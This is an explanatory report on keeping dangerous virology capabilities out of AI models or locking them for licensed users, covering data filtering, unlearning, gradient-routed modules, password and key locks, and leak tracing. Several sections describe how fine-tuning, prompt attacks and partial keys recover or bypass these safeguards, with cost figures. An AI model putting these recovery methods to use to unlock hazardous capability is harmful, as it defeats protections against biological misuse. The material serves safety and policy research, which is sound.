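In the example, the researcher who takes a copy to a job in another country has reexported it, and so has the laboratory that moves its computing to a data centre abroad. If the module needs a license, both have broken the law unless they obtained one. If it is EAR99, both moves are probably legal unless the destination or recipient is barred, and the developer would have to rely on its contract to prevent them. The staff member who starts asking how a virus might escape antibodies has exported nothing, and export law would apply to that person only if the work served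 a weapon.

### Could BIS write a dormant-capability rule for AI?

Cryptographic activation lets a company ship routers with their encryption switched off, so that the main export control doesn't apply until a customer asks for the key. BIS could try to write a similar rule for AI that would treat a model with a locked virology capability as an ordinary model until someone unlocked that capability.

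The rule would need a definition of the locked capability. For encryption this is easy, because the main entry covers ciphers with keys longer than 56 bits and a manufacturer knows how long its keys are. Virology skill has no such number, but BIS could use test scores. China's draft takes this approach in an entry covering AI agents that can split a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the parts. But a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries to get the best out of it, and a developer might report a low one. BIS would also have to raise the threshold as published models improved, or it would be restricting capabilities that anyone could download.

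Activation keys for encryption must be bound to a single item or customer. A developer could easily satisfy the wording of this condition by giving each laboratory a different key. But while a router's key changes only one router, a key that decrypts a module produces a file of weights that runs on any suitable computer without a key, so the binding would end with the first use.

The encryption rule also requires a secure mechanism. For AI, a key that nobody can guess would not be enough, because if the shipped weights still contain the capability, a user might recover it by fine-tuning without the key. BIS would have to decide how hard a mechanism must be to bypass before it counts as secure, and it has never specified this even for routers.

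If the developer hides the capability inside a general model and posts the weights, the locked part is published along with the rest of the file. The EAR would not apply to any of it, so BIS would have nothing to exempt or control when a customer received the key. To change that, BIS would first have to make an exception to section 734.7, which the people who publish weights would probably challenge in court.

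A rule for a separate, encrypted module is more realistic. The general model would stay outside the EAR. The encrypted file would carry no special control while nobody had the key, so the developer could distribute it as freely as Cisco ships its routers. Giving a named laboratory the key would require whatever license the module itself required, and the laboratory would need permission to move the decrypted weights to another country. To protect the module after decryption, BIS could adopt a condition from the abandoned Diffusion Rule that would require the laboratory to keep the weights in a facility that meets security guidelines.

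## Dividing a model into parts with separate capabilities

Restricting a virology module achieves little if the general model that anyone can download already has most of the same knowledge. Encryption companies hardly had this problem, because programmers had written the ciphers as separate code that could be left out of the exported product. An AI model acquires its knowledge of virology during training, so the developer has to organise the training to keep that knowledge out of the general model or collect it in a removable part.

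### Why a finished model has no seams

A language model learns by predicting text. A program cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model guesses each token from the ones before it. The *loss* measures how far off the guesses were. After each batch of text, the training program calculates each weight's *gradient*, which is how a small change to that weight would affect the loss. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

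A batch of virology papers therefore changes the same weights as a batch of recipes or court judgments. This procedure doesn't confine knowledge of virology to particular weights, and much of what helps to predict a virology paper, such as grammar, statistics and cell biology, also helps to predict other texts. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that large-scale pretraining gives models capabilities almost indiscriminately. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English documents that happened to contain a few French phrases.

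In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains several alternative blocks called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The router is trained only to lower the loss, so it may send neighbouring tokens of the same virology paper to different experts. In *EMO* (2026), the router instead chooses one pool of experts for each document, because a document usually covers one subject. Groups of experts then specialised without anyone labelling the subjects. A licensor needs more control than this, because it has to decide in advance which part will contain the virology knowledge.

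### Unlearning: removing a capability afterwards

A developer with a finished model can try *unlearning*, further training to remove a particular capability. One method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes text on the unwanted subject and is meant to preserve them for everything else. Another, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about that subject.

Models that have unlearned a subject can do badly on tests of it, but a small amount of fine-tuning often restores the capability, as Deeb and Roger found in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured how much biology text a model needed to match one trained on all the data. After the unlearning method RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens, while models that had never trained on the biology articles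 needed 85 million or more.

The capability can even return by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suppressed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology with a related technique called circuit breaking, but the suppression soon stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. This is probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights. An unlearned model would therefore be a poor choice for the public half of a licensing scheme.

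### Filtering the training data

A more reliable way to keep a capability out of a model is to remove the relevant material before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They compiled a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. In the full procedure, a small AI classifier then decided which flagged documents to remove, and the whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data.

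The filtered models did no better than chance on dual-use biology questions when they had to judge each answer separately. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did.

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a harmless article with one sensitive sentence could stay in. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

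*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this kind of data selection as effective at limiting dual-use knowledge, but expensive and error-prone. For licensing, the bigger drawback is that each capability profile needs its own full training run.

### Adding the capability back: adapters and experts

It takes less compute to train one general model on filtered data and then add the sensitive subject separately. The added part could be a LoRA adapter, a small correction to the base model's weights. In one of the experiments described below, a typical block of weights is a 1,600 by 6,400 table, or about 10 million numbers. The adapter's correction to that block is the product of two narrow tables, 1,600 by 128 and 128 by 6,400, which together contain about 1 million numbers.

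Putting a capability in a separate adapter works only if the base model lacks that capability. An adapter trained on an unfiltered model could still improve its answers, but people without the adapter could get much of the same knowledge from the base model. Adapters also have limited capacity and may not learn as much as a model could from full pretraining.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a way for organisations to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Shi and colleagues trained a public model of 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. Each data owner then continued training a copy on 50 billion tokens of its own. The combined model had eight experts and 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion were active at a time. Because the owners train separately, the model can run with or without a particular owner's expert. A virus research institute could train the virology module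 on its own unpublished data without showing that data to the AI developer.

FlexOlmo freezes the layers that all experts share while each owner trains an expert. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that this works for pretraining but not for post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. In post-training, the researchers had to let each expert change the shared layers and then average the different versions. For a licensor, that could spread some of the sensitive capability into layers that everyone receives. Training an expert only on specialist data also badly damaged its general abilities, so the researchers mixed in general data.

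### Gradient-routed modules

The developer can also create the modules during pretraining. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling which weights each piece of data may change. The training program does this by blocking gradients from reaching chosen parts of the network. Virology text can then change only the weights set aside for virology, even if the rest of the network helped to predict it.

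Roland and colleagues built this idea into a design called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Every layer of an ordinary language model contains a block of simple processing units known as an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the *core* and adds a much smaller block beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is the sum of the active blocks:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

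Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the layer, E₁ is the core block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch with the value 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. To give a laboratory virology and nothing else, the developer sets the virology switch to 1 and the other modules' switches to 0. A module whose switch is 0 adds nothing to the output, so the developer can delete its weights from the file altogether. (Leaving them in the file behind a lock is a different design, which the next section covers.)

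During training, the subject of each batch determines which parts of the model make the prediction and which are updated afterward. In this table, "core" includes all the weights that the subjects share, not just the core block.

| Batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, sometimes with one module chosen at random | Every part that took part |
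| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core only some of the time |
| Text with no label | The core and all the modules | All of them |

In the main experiment, a randomly chosen module was active on a fifth of the general batches, which taught the core to work properly with or without a module. The core also learned from about half of the sensitive batches, so the version that the developer would publish has had some training on virology, unlike a model trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues allowed this because the core and the modules both work better when the core learns a little from every subject. They therefore needed to measure how much it weakened the separation.

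### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as a *compute ratio*, which compares a model with a baseline of the same size that trained on everything. They find the point in the baseline's training at which it had the same loss on virology text as the model. The compute ratio is the amount of training the baseline had received by then, divided by the amount it needed to reach its final loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts virology text as well as the fully trained baseline, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

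The lookup uses a curve fitted to the baseline's results, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−α, where L is the loss after s steps of training and A, s₀ and α are constants. If s₀ is small enough to ignore, the compute ratio is (baseline's final loss ÷ model's loss)^(1/α).

Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that α is 0.1 and the baseline has a final virology loss of 2.00. With its virology module removed, GRAM has a loss of 2.14. The ratio is (2.00 ÷ 2.14)^10, or about 0.51. A 7% higher loss is therefore equivalent to losing about half the training compute, because small improvements in loss late in training take a great deal of computing.

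A developer wants a ratio near 1 for general text and for the subjects a customer has paid for, and a low ratio for the subjects it has removed. The ratio for a removed subject does not fall to zero, because a model that knows English and some biology can predict much of any virology paper. The ratio measures text prediction, which is related to skill but not identical to it, so a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model has 60% of a virologist's skill.

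### How well the modules worked

The researchers began with a very small model (26 million weights) and 2 million children's stories on 48 topics. They treated four topics as sensitive, including alien encounters. They gave the model the beginning of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house. The model continued with an alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields without the module.

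| Method (children's stories) | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, a separate model for each profile | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering almost exactly. The gap between kept and removed topics is modest, probably because most of what makes one children's story predictable applies to the others. The researchers also varied how often the core learned from sensitive text. Going from never to always raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed topics and from 0.88 to 1.04 for kept topics. A developer can thus choose how much quality to give up for better separation.

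The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Roland and colleagues added about 40 million tokens on each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. They compared five capability profiles, one with no sensitive subjects and four with a single subject each. Filtering needed a separate training run for each profile, while GRAM produced all five in one run with the same amount of computing as the baseline.

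GRAM and the LoRA adapters both produced results close to those of filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. The virology module had 49 million weights, about 6% of the model's size. At two bytes a weight, it would take up under 100 megabytes, so the researcher in the running example could easily carry a copy out of the laboratory.

They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and compared the profile that keeps only virology. The results for GRAM and the adapters stayed close to those for filtering at every size. As the models grew, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind the baseline, presumably because a large model's remaining improvement on a subject comes from specialist knowledge that general text cannot supply. The researchers made only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's result for virology at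 5 billion weights was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

Roland and colleagues point out that, despite this trend, larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A developer's next public model could therefore have a lower compute ratio and still be better at virology without the module than its current model is with it.

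GRAM did better than adapters in two situations, one of which was when several modules were active at once, as they would be for a customer that had licensed more than one. With all four GRAM modules switched on, virology performance stayed at the level it had reached with the virology module alone. With all four adapters switched on, performance fell in every subject. The researchers have no firm explanation for this, and GRAM had never trained with all its modules active. The difference probably comes from how the modules are trained rather than from their shape, because in a separate test with models of 100 million weights, GRAM worked about equally well with LoRA adapters as its modules.

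GRAM's other advantage appeared when labels were missing. A real training set contains trillions of tokens, so nobody will have labelled all the virology in it correctly. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and trained models of 400 million weights. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so some virology went into the base model. Their compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.85, against 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM's score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

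A likely reason is that a module that already handles virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text, leaving less for the core to learn. Shilov and colleagues observed the same pattern with a similar method. Both results are limited because Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, whereas in practice a classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as papers in other languages or sensitive passages in unusual places. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

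### Recovering a withheld capability by fine-tuning

Roland and colleagues also tested whether someone with the general model could train the missing capability back in. They fine-tuned each 800-million-weight model on 512 passages from a removed subject, each 1,024 tokens long. They made up to 200 passes through this text and kept the best result. GRAM and the adapters' base model resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, while the unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost.

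This opponent was very limited. The 512 passages contain about half a million tokens, roughly 1.3% of what each module had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues gave their attacker almost 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery even from filtered models when an opponent has substantially more data or computing. They took their virology papers from Europe PMC, a public archive, so an opponent could collect the same 40 million tokens and train a similar module.

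The cost of computing would not stop such a person. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost about $50 in rented chips. They also tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, removing all viral proteins from the training data and then fine-tuning on those proteins. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, recovered its lost ability for $47 to $79.

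Larger models took more computing to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery also required a larger share of the original training data as models grew, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the share shrank. If Maiwald and colleagues are right, recovery could become a serious expense for the largest models, but nobody has tested this on models near that size.

Data may be a bigger obstacle to attackers than computing. The dual-use biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Data that would help someone build a weapon should be harder to assemble, though they concede that nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. The results from protein models also suggest that data is an obstacle. Removing one virus family from the training data mostly affected performance on that family, so the models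 needed data on a particular family to perform well on it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to sensitive data could be a useful addition to filtering.

Withholding the virology module therefore restricts outsiders only to the extent that its training data is hard to get. If the developer trained it on published papers, the person in the running example could cheaply recover much of its capability by fine-tuning the general model on such papers. A module trained on unpublished experiments, or on corrections from experienced virologists, would be much harder to reproduce.

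An outsider can also put the information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the summary of a biology paper with each question, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models worse at using the summaries, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and summaries together. In a discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether removing knowledge would still matter once models could work it out themselves. Another participant replied that the developer of a closed model could watch for virology material in users' prompts, and that processing this material would at least take more computing. Monitoring prompts does not help with local deployment, where the developer doesn't see them.

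O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of hosted models could use this weakness by leaving sensitive knowledge out of a model and letting trusted users connect it to a restricted library of documents. A library could also serve as a module for local deployment, but it would be even easier to copy and use than a set of weights, because it would work with any capable model.

Researchers are also trying to make the general model harder to retrain. *DETER* (2026) filters the training data and also interrupts pretraining at regular intervals to suppress the unwanted capability. It does both because filtered data still teaches some of the unwanted subject, while a stricter filter also removes useful knowledge.

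### Capabilities that overlap

All these methods assume that a sensitive capability is distinct enough to separate. Critics can reasonably object that the most worrying capabilities are not. Finding a flaw in a program is the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it, and a virologist needs to know immunology, genetics and medicine. Removing everything that contributes to the dangerous capability makes the general model worse for everyone, but if the developer removes only the obviously dangerous material, the model may be able to work out the rest.

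Proteins separated most cleanly. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data, the models' predictions for other proteins hardly changed. But the largest filtered model, which was worse than the unfiltered model at predicting the effects of viral mutations, closed 63% of that gap after further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone. The unfiltered model used for this comparison had not received the further training.

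Medicine and biology were harder to separate. Rathi and Radford's models scored near chance on medical exam questions, lost a little accuracy on biology, and lost none on other sciences. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When they filtered out only biology, restoring the missing knowledge took 85 million tokens of text. Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well raised this only to 92 million. Restoring the knowledge also took 92 million tokens with their gradient-routing method, which let the model learn from those neighbouring subjects but used more computing to reach the same general performance.

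Sorting the documents also causes losses. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien's classifier can catch 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but at that setting more than half of what it flags is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues saw no drop in performance on ordinary high-school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that check because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous material. The check therefore doesn't show the effect on legitimate virologists, which a licensor would want to know.

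Cybersecurity is the least certain of the subjects that Roland and colleagues tested. Their cybersecurity data consisted of papers on operating systems, networks, security and cryptography, so the module covered defence as well as attack. The core still trained on billions of tokens of ordinary computer code. Without the module, the model was worse at predicting security papers, but the researchers did not test whether it could still find and exploit flaws, as a model that writes code well might. Among individual words, removing a module mainly worsened the prediction of specialist terms, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes. This suggests that removing a module mostly removes factual knowledge of a field. Hacking depends more on general skill with code, so it would probably be much harder to remove.

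Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. Virology seems to fall between proteins and hacking in how easily it can be separated. It has its own literature and vocabulary, which helps, but it shares laboratory methods with the rest of biology, so a general model that could explain how to grow harmless cells would be of some use to someone working with a virus.

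Modules also divide knowledge by subject rather than by purpose. The virology module in the experiment covered everything in its papers, including vaccine research and work on how viruses evade antibodies. Approved laboratories would therefore get both kinds of knowledge, while everyone else would lose access to both. How much this burdens people without approval depends on how narrowly the developer defines the subject, and fine adjustments are not easy after filtering. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could identify medical text but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

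### The distance to frontier models

None of these experiments used a model close to the size of the leading ones. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, while Kimi K3, one of the Chinese models affected by the draft export rules, has more than 2 trillion. The trend up to 5 billion weights is encouraging, but the researchers have not checked whether it continues in larger models. They also measured only text prediction, though a laboratory would want to know whether the module helps it plan experiments, and a government would want to know whether the general model can still help someone make a virus.

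The more serious gap is that Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation lasts through post-training, when a developer teaches the model to follow instructions and rewards it for good answers. This stage normally changes all the weights, so if the examples include biology questions, the core could learn some of what pretraining had kept out of it. Developers also often train models on answers from stronger models, which could introduce sensitive knowledge that no filter had checked.

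The limited evidence on later training is mixed but not discouraging. When Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from the training data, their largest models remained very poor at medical questions even after chat training. The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse such questions, and did so about twice as often as unfiltered ones. A public model could therefore learn to refuse virologists' questions and suggest that they apply for the licensed version. But the tested models had only 1.8 billion weights, and their chat training was much simpler than a commercial assistant's.

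Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM with the software company AE Studio, has not used it in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. Putting it into a production system would take considerable work. AE Studio's company newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned the research as a promising way to make models with published weights safer.

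GRAM modules train together with the rest of the model, so a developer must decide which subjects are sensitive before the most expensive stage of training begins. If it discovers a dangerous capability later, it has to retrain the model or settle for unlearning. Adapters are more flexible because the developer can make a new one for a finished base model at any time. But excluding another subject from the base model's knowledge is equally hard with either method.

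## Locking a capability so that only key holders can use it

A developer can ship a sensitive capability to everyone in locked form instead of leaving it out of the general model. Cisco does this with encryption in its routers. If the model's weights are published, the lock has to withstand people who can read and change every one of them.

### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest lock is a password that users type along with their question. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models fine-tuned to do well on certain problems only when the prompt began and ended with the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The models learned to imitate a strong model's answers to training problems that included this password and a weak model's answers to the rest. Most of the problems without the password had a wrong one instead, such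 as "Password: 1234". The researchers wanted models with a known hidden ability so that they could study how to bring it out, and did not propose the password as a security measure.

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned the same idea into access control. The key was a string of ten random tokens that an authorised user puts in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's question. The researchers trained the model on pairs of answers, adjusting its weights to favour a detailed reply when a medical question came with the key and a refusal when it didn't. They took about 7,300 exchanges from an online medical forum and set aside a fifth for testing. After training on the rest, three Llama models chose correctly between answering and refusing at least 99.7% of the time. All the wrong keys the researchers tried failed.

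Guessing a ten-token key is infeasible, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 possible keys. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to answer without the key, because the training only taught the model when to answer and left the medical knowledge in the weights. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the password-locking researchers recovered the hidden abilities with a small number of demonstrations. Further fine-tuning can also reverse unlearning.

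Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system has only two levels of access and a single fixed key, which someone could leak. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes separate keys for general, coding and mathematical use, and scrambles the model's internal signals when the key is missing. It offers "access control, not cryptographic secrecy", and its design assumes that the user does not control a secret on the server. That assumption fails when a laboratory runs its own copy, because the laboratory then controls the server too.

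### Adapters that make a model refuse

Adapters usually add a capability, but in *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) trained adapters that make a model refuse questions on one subject, such as mathematics or database queries. The base model can answer questions on all the subjects, and the company that runs it attaches a refusal adapter for each subject the customer has not paid for. The company recognises customers by their accounts, so there is no password to steal or share.

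To make the refusals hard to get around, He and colleagues searched during training for the small changes to the model's internal signals that were most likely to make it answer, and trained it to refuse despite them. When they attached several adapters at once, the model began refusing everything and sometimes only repeated "sorry". They solved this by limiting the combined strength of the adapters in each layer to no more than that of the strongest single one.

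The locked models, which had 7 or 8 billion weights, refused every ordinary question on a locked subject, and their performance on other subjects fell by at most 7%. Prompts designed to defeat refusals succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% against password locks. Each adapter was under 2% of the model's size.

Locket works well for a hosted service, but it would offer little protection on a laboratory's own computer, where the user could run the base model without the adapters. The developer could merge the adapters into the weights before shipping the model, but He and colleagues accept that people with access to a model's weights can reactivate locked features by fine-tuning. They designed Locket only for customers who never receive the weights.

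### Encrypting the module's file

If the capability is in a separate module, as in GRAM, the developer can encrypt the module's file and publish it alongside the general model. This protects the capability much better than a trained refusal does, because nobody can fine-tune or prompt the module without the key.

Giving each laboratory its own key does not help after decryption, because the weights then work without one. A published encrypted file also has to stay secure for as long as the capability is dangerous, because anyone can save a copy and open it years later if a key leaks or somebody finds a flaw in the cipher.

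Encryption needs a file that contains only the sensitive part, which an ordinary model does not have.

### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues built the lock into the model itself. In their *tiered language models*, the published weights work as an ordinary model, and the secret key is a list of weights to swap. Some swaps exchange two attention heads, which help the model relate each word to earlier ones, but most exchange two of the simple processing units in the MLP blocks. Each swap is between different layers. The key moves about 5% of the weights without changing their values.

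This method doesn't work on a finished model, because each layer depends on what the others have learned. Shuffling 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an existing model, lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 74.7% to 50.8%. A tiered model therefore has to learn to work with its weights in both arrangements, and its training has two stages.

The first stage is pretraining on public text, in which the model predicts the next token in both the public and the keyed arrangement. Training updates the movable 5% of the weights using only the keyed arrangement's errors, and the other 95% using the errors of both equally. Because the movable weights are never adjusted to reduce the public arrangement's errors, that arrangement comes to rely mostly on the other weights.

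In the second stage, the developer trains the keyed arrangement on private data, such as virology papers. The 95% stay frozen, and the movable weights change to reduce this loss:

total loss = keyed model's error on private text + β × change in the public model's predictions on public text

The first term trains the keyed model on the private subject. The second measures how far the public model's next-token probabilities have drifted from those it gave before this stage. Without it, training could damage the public model, because both arrangements share the movable weights. The constant β scales the second term, and the researchers set it to 0.1. In their tests, a smaller β let the keyed model learn more but changed the public model's behaviour more.

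### What the key unlocked

The researchers trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights. Models this small cannot have truly dangerous abilities, so they locked three harmless ones:

| Private training data | Model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of Spanish | 650 million | Predicts Spanish steadily better and English as well as before | No better at Spanish |
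| Examples of following instructions | 650 million | Wins over 85% of comparisons judged by another AI model, up from about 50% | Wins about 15% |
| 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Recalls every age, profession, hobby and salary | Recalls none |

Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computing required. In a test with the smaller model, the researchers trained the keyed arrangement only at every twentieth step, which added about 5% to the computing and worked almost as well. The public model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary one to reach the same loss. The researchers trained the main models in both arrangements at every step, so there is less evidence for training the keyed arrangement only occasionally.

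The key is very small because it lists only positions. El Feghali and colleagues compared it with a LoRA adapter containing 1% as many weights as the model, which learned Spanish about as well as the 180-million-weight keyed model. The key sizes are theoretical minimums, and the figures for the largest models are calculations:

| Weights in the model | LoRA adapter | Key |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB |
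| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB |
| 1 billion | 16 MiB | 16.70 KiB |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 266 KiB |
| 200 billion | 3.7 GiB | 539 KiB |

The small size of the keys has been presented as an advantage over adapters. It makes keys easy to deliver, but also easy to leak, since even the key for a model with 200 billion weights could be sent as an email attachment.

If N units can move and a key makes k swaps, there are N! ÷ ((N − 2k)! × 2^k × k!) possible keys. Six units and two swaps allow 45. The smallest key in the table takes about 48,000 bits to write down, so there are roughly 2^48,000 keys of that kind. An attacker could not try them all but may find a shortcut, as SudoLM's unguessable password shows.

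### Attacks on the rearranged model

El Feghali and colleagues tested their lock on the model that had memorised the 400 biographies. One simulated attacker had half of the biographies but no key, and fine-tuned the public model on that half. The model learned those 200 within a few passes through the data, but got none of the other 200 right even after 100 passes. Models that had never seen any of the biographies also got none of the other 200 right.

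The result is encouraging, since a few demonstrations had been enough to undo password locks. But invented biographies suit the lock unusually well because you can't infer one person's salary from another's, whereas facts about viruses are connected. An outsider could also ignore the lock and fine-tune the public model on published virology papers, as they could with a filtered model. The developer would still have to filter virology out of the public training text, or the public model would learn it from there.

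The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew part of the key. They tested 100 random portions of the swaps at each size, and recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply. The near-zero recall matters because an attacker who could see the answers improve with each correct swap might work out the key a piece at a time. However, the researchers measured only whether the model produced the right words, and a more sensitive measure might reveal progress earlier.

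The private training also left a trace in the published weights, where the movable MLP units tended to have smaller weights than the rest. An attacker who knew how many movable units there were and picked those with the smallest weights would be right about 54% of the time in the biography model. This narrows the search, though it doesn't reveal which units trade places with which.

The paper offers no cryptographic proof that the key is hard to recover, and the researchers did not try more sophisticated attacks, such as a systematic search for the swaps or an analysis of the model's internal activity. An attacker could take as long as they liked, because the developer could not repair a weak lock in copies people had already downloaded.

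Tiered models are the most promising of these locks for a developer that wants to publish a single complete model. El Feghali and colleagues argue that withholding weights prevents outside researchers from studying them. This is a fair objection to separate modules, but withholding a virology capability is safer. An attacker who breaks the lock on a published model can use a capability that is already in every copy, whereas someone who wants a withheld module still has to get it from a person who holds one.

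### After a legitimate unlock

Even a perfect lock no longer protects a capability once the developer gives somebody the key. In El Feghali and colleagues' software, applying the key rewrites the weights in their new positions, which takes a few milliseconds for a model with a billion weights. The laboratory could then save the result as an ordinary model that needs no key. The researcher in the running example who leaves with a copy on a drive could take either this file or the much smaller key.

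A tiered model's key works on every downloaded copy, whereas a Cisco activation key works on only one machine. The developer could try to give each laboratory a different key, but El Feghali and colleagues' method for multiple keys needs a separate block of weights for each one. They trained a model with three keys, one each for German, Turkish and Spanish, and each key moves 5% of the weights. At that size, 20 keys would use up the whole model, so 200 laboratories would have to share keys.

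The developer also cannot revoke a key. It can pay to pretrain a new model with a new key, but the old key still works on the old weights. Encrypted modules have a similar problem, because a new key protects only future versions. To let a laboratory use a module without giving it the weights, the developer would need hardware that decrypts and runs the module where the user cannot read it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard for this, whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

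### How likely a leak is

If a developer licenses 200 laboratories, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking the key or the unlocked weights, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. For n laboratories, each with a yearly leak chance of p, the chance of at least one leak within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t).

| Laboratories | Yearly chance of a leak at each | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
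|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 87% | More than 99.9% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 63% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

Licensing a tenth as many laboratories reduces the risk of a leak about as much as making each one ten times more careful, and is probably easier. To keep the yearly chance of a leak below 10% with 200 laboratories, each would have to leak less than once in about 1,900 years.

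The 1% is an assumption, and the leaks would not be fully independent. If all the laboratories used the same flawed software, one hacker might steal from many of them at once. For the same average risk, correlated leaks make a year without any leak more likely, but this hardly helps the developer because the first leak releases the capability permanently.

Real cases suggest that 1% is not especially pessimistic. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model for download by approved researchers, according to a letter published by Senator Hawley's office (2023). On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Its chief executive said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked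 it, VentureBeat reported.

The number of licensees also understates the number of people who could leak. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a report that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, since its release. Anthropic had limited the model to 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, pointed out that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could shut intruders out once it found them, which a developer whose weights had leaked could not do.

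### Tracing a leaked copy

A developer that cannot prevent every leak may still be able to trace one to its source by putting a different hidden mark in each laboratory's copy and checking the mark if a copy turns up elsewhere.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses secret questions to mark a model. Before sharing a copy, the developer fine-tunes it to give a particular unusual answer to each question. The answers are sensible but unlikely words, which disturb the model less than random ones would. The researchers put 24,576 of these marks into a model with 8 billion weights without noticeably harming it. The developer can check a suspect model for the marks by asking it the questions, even if somebody else is hosting it.

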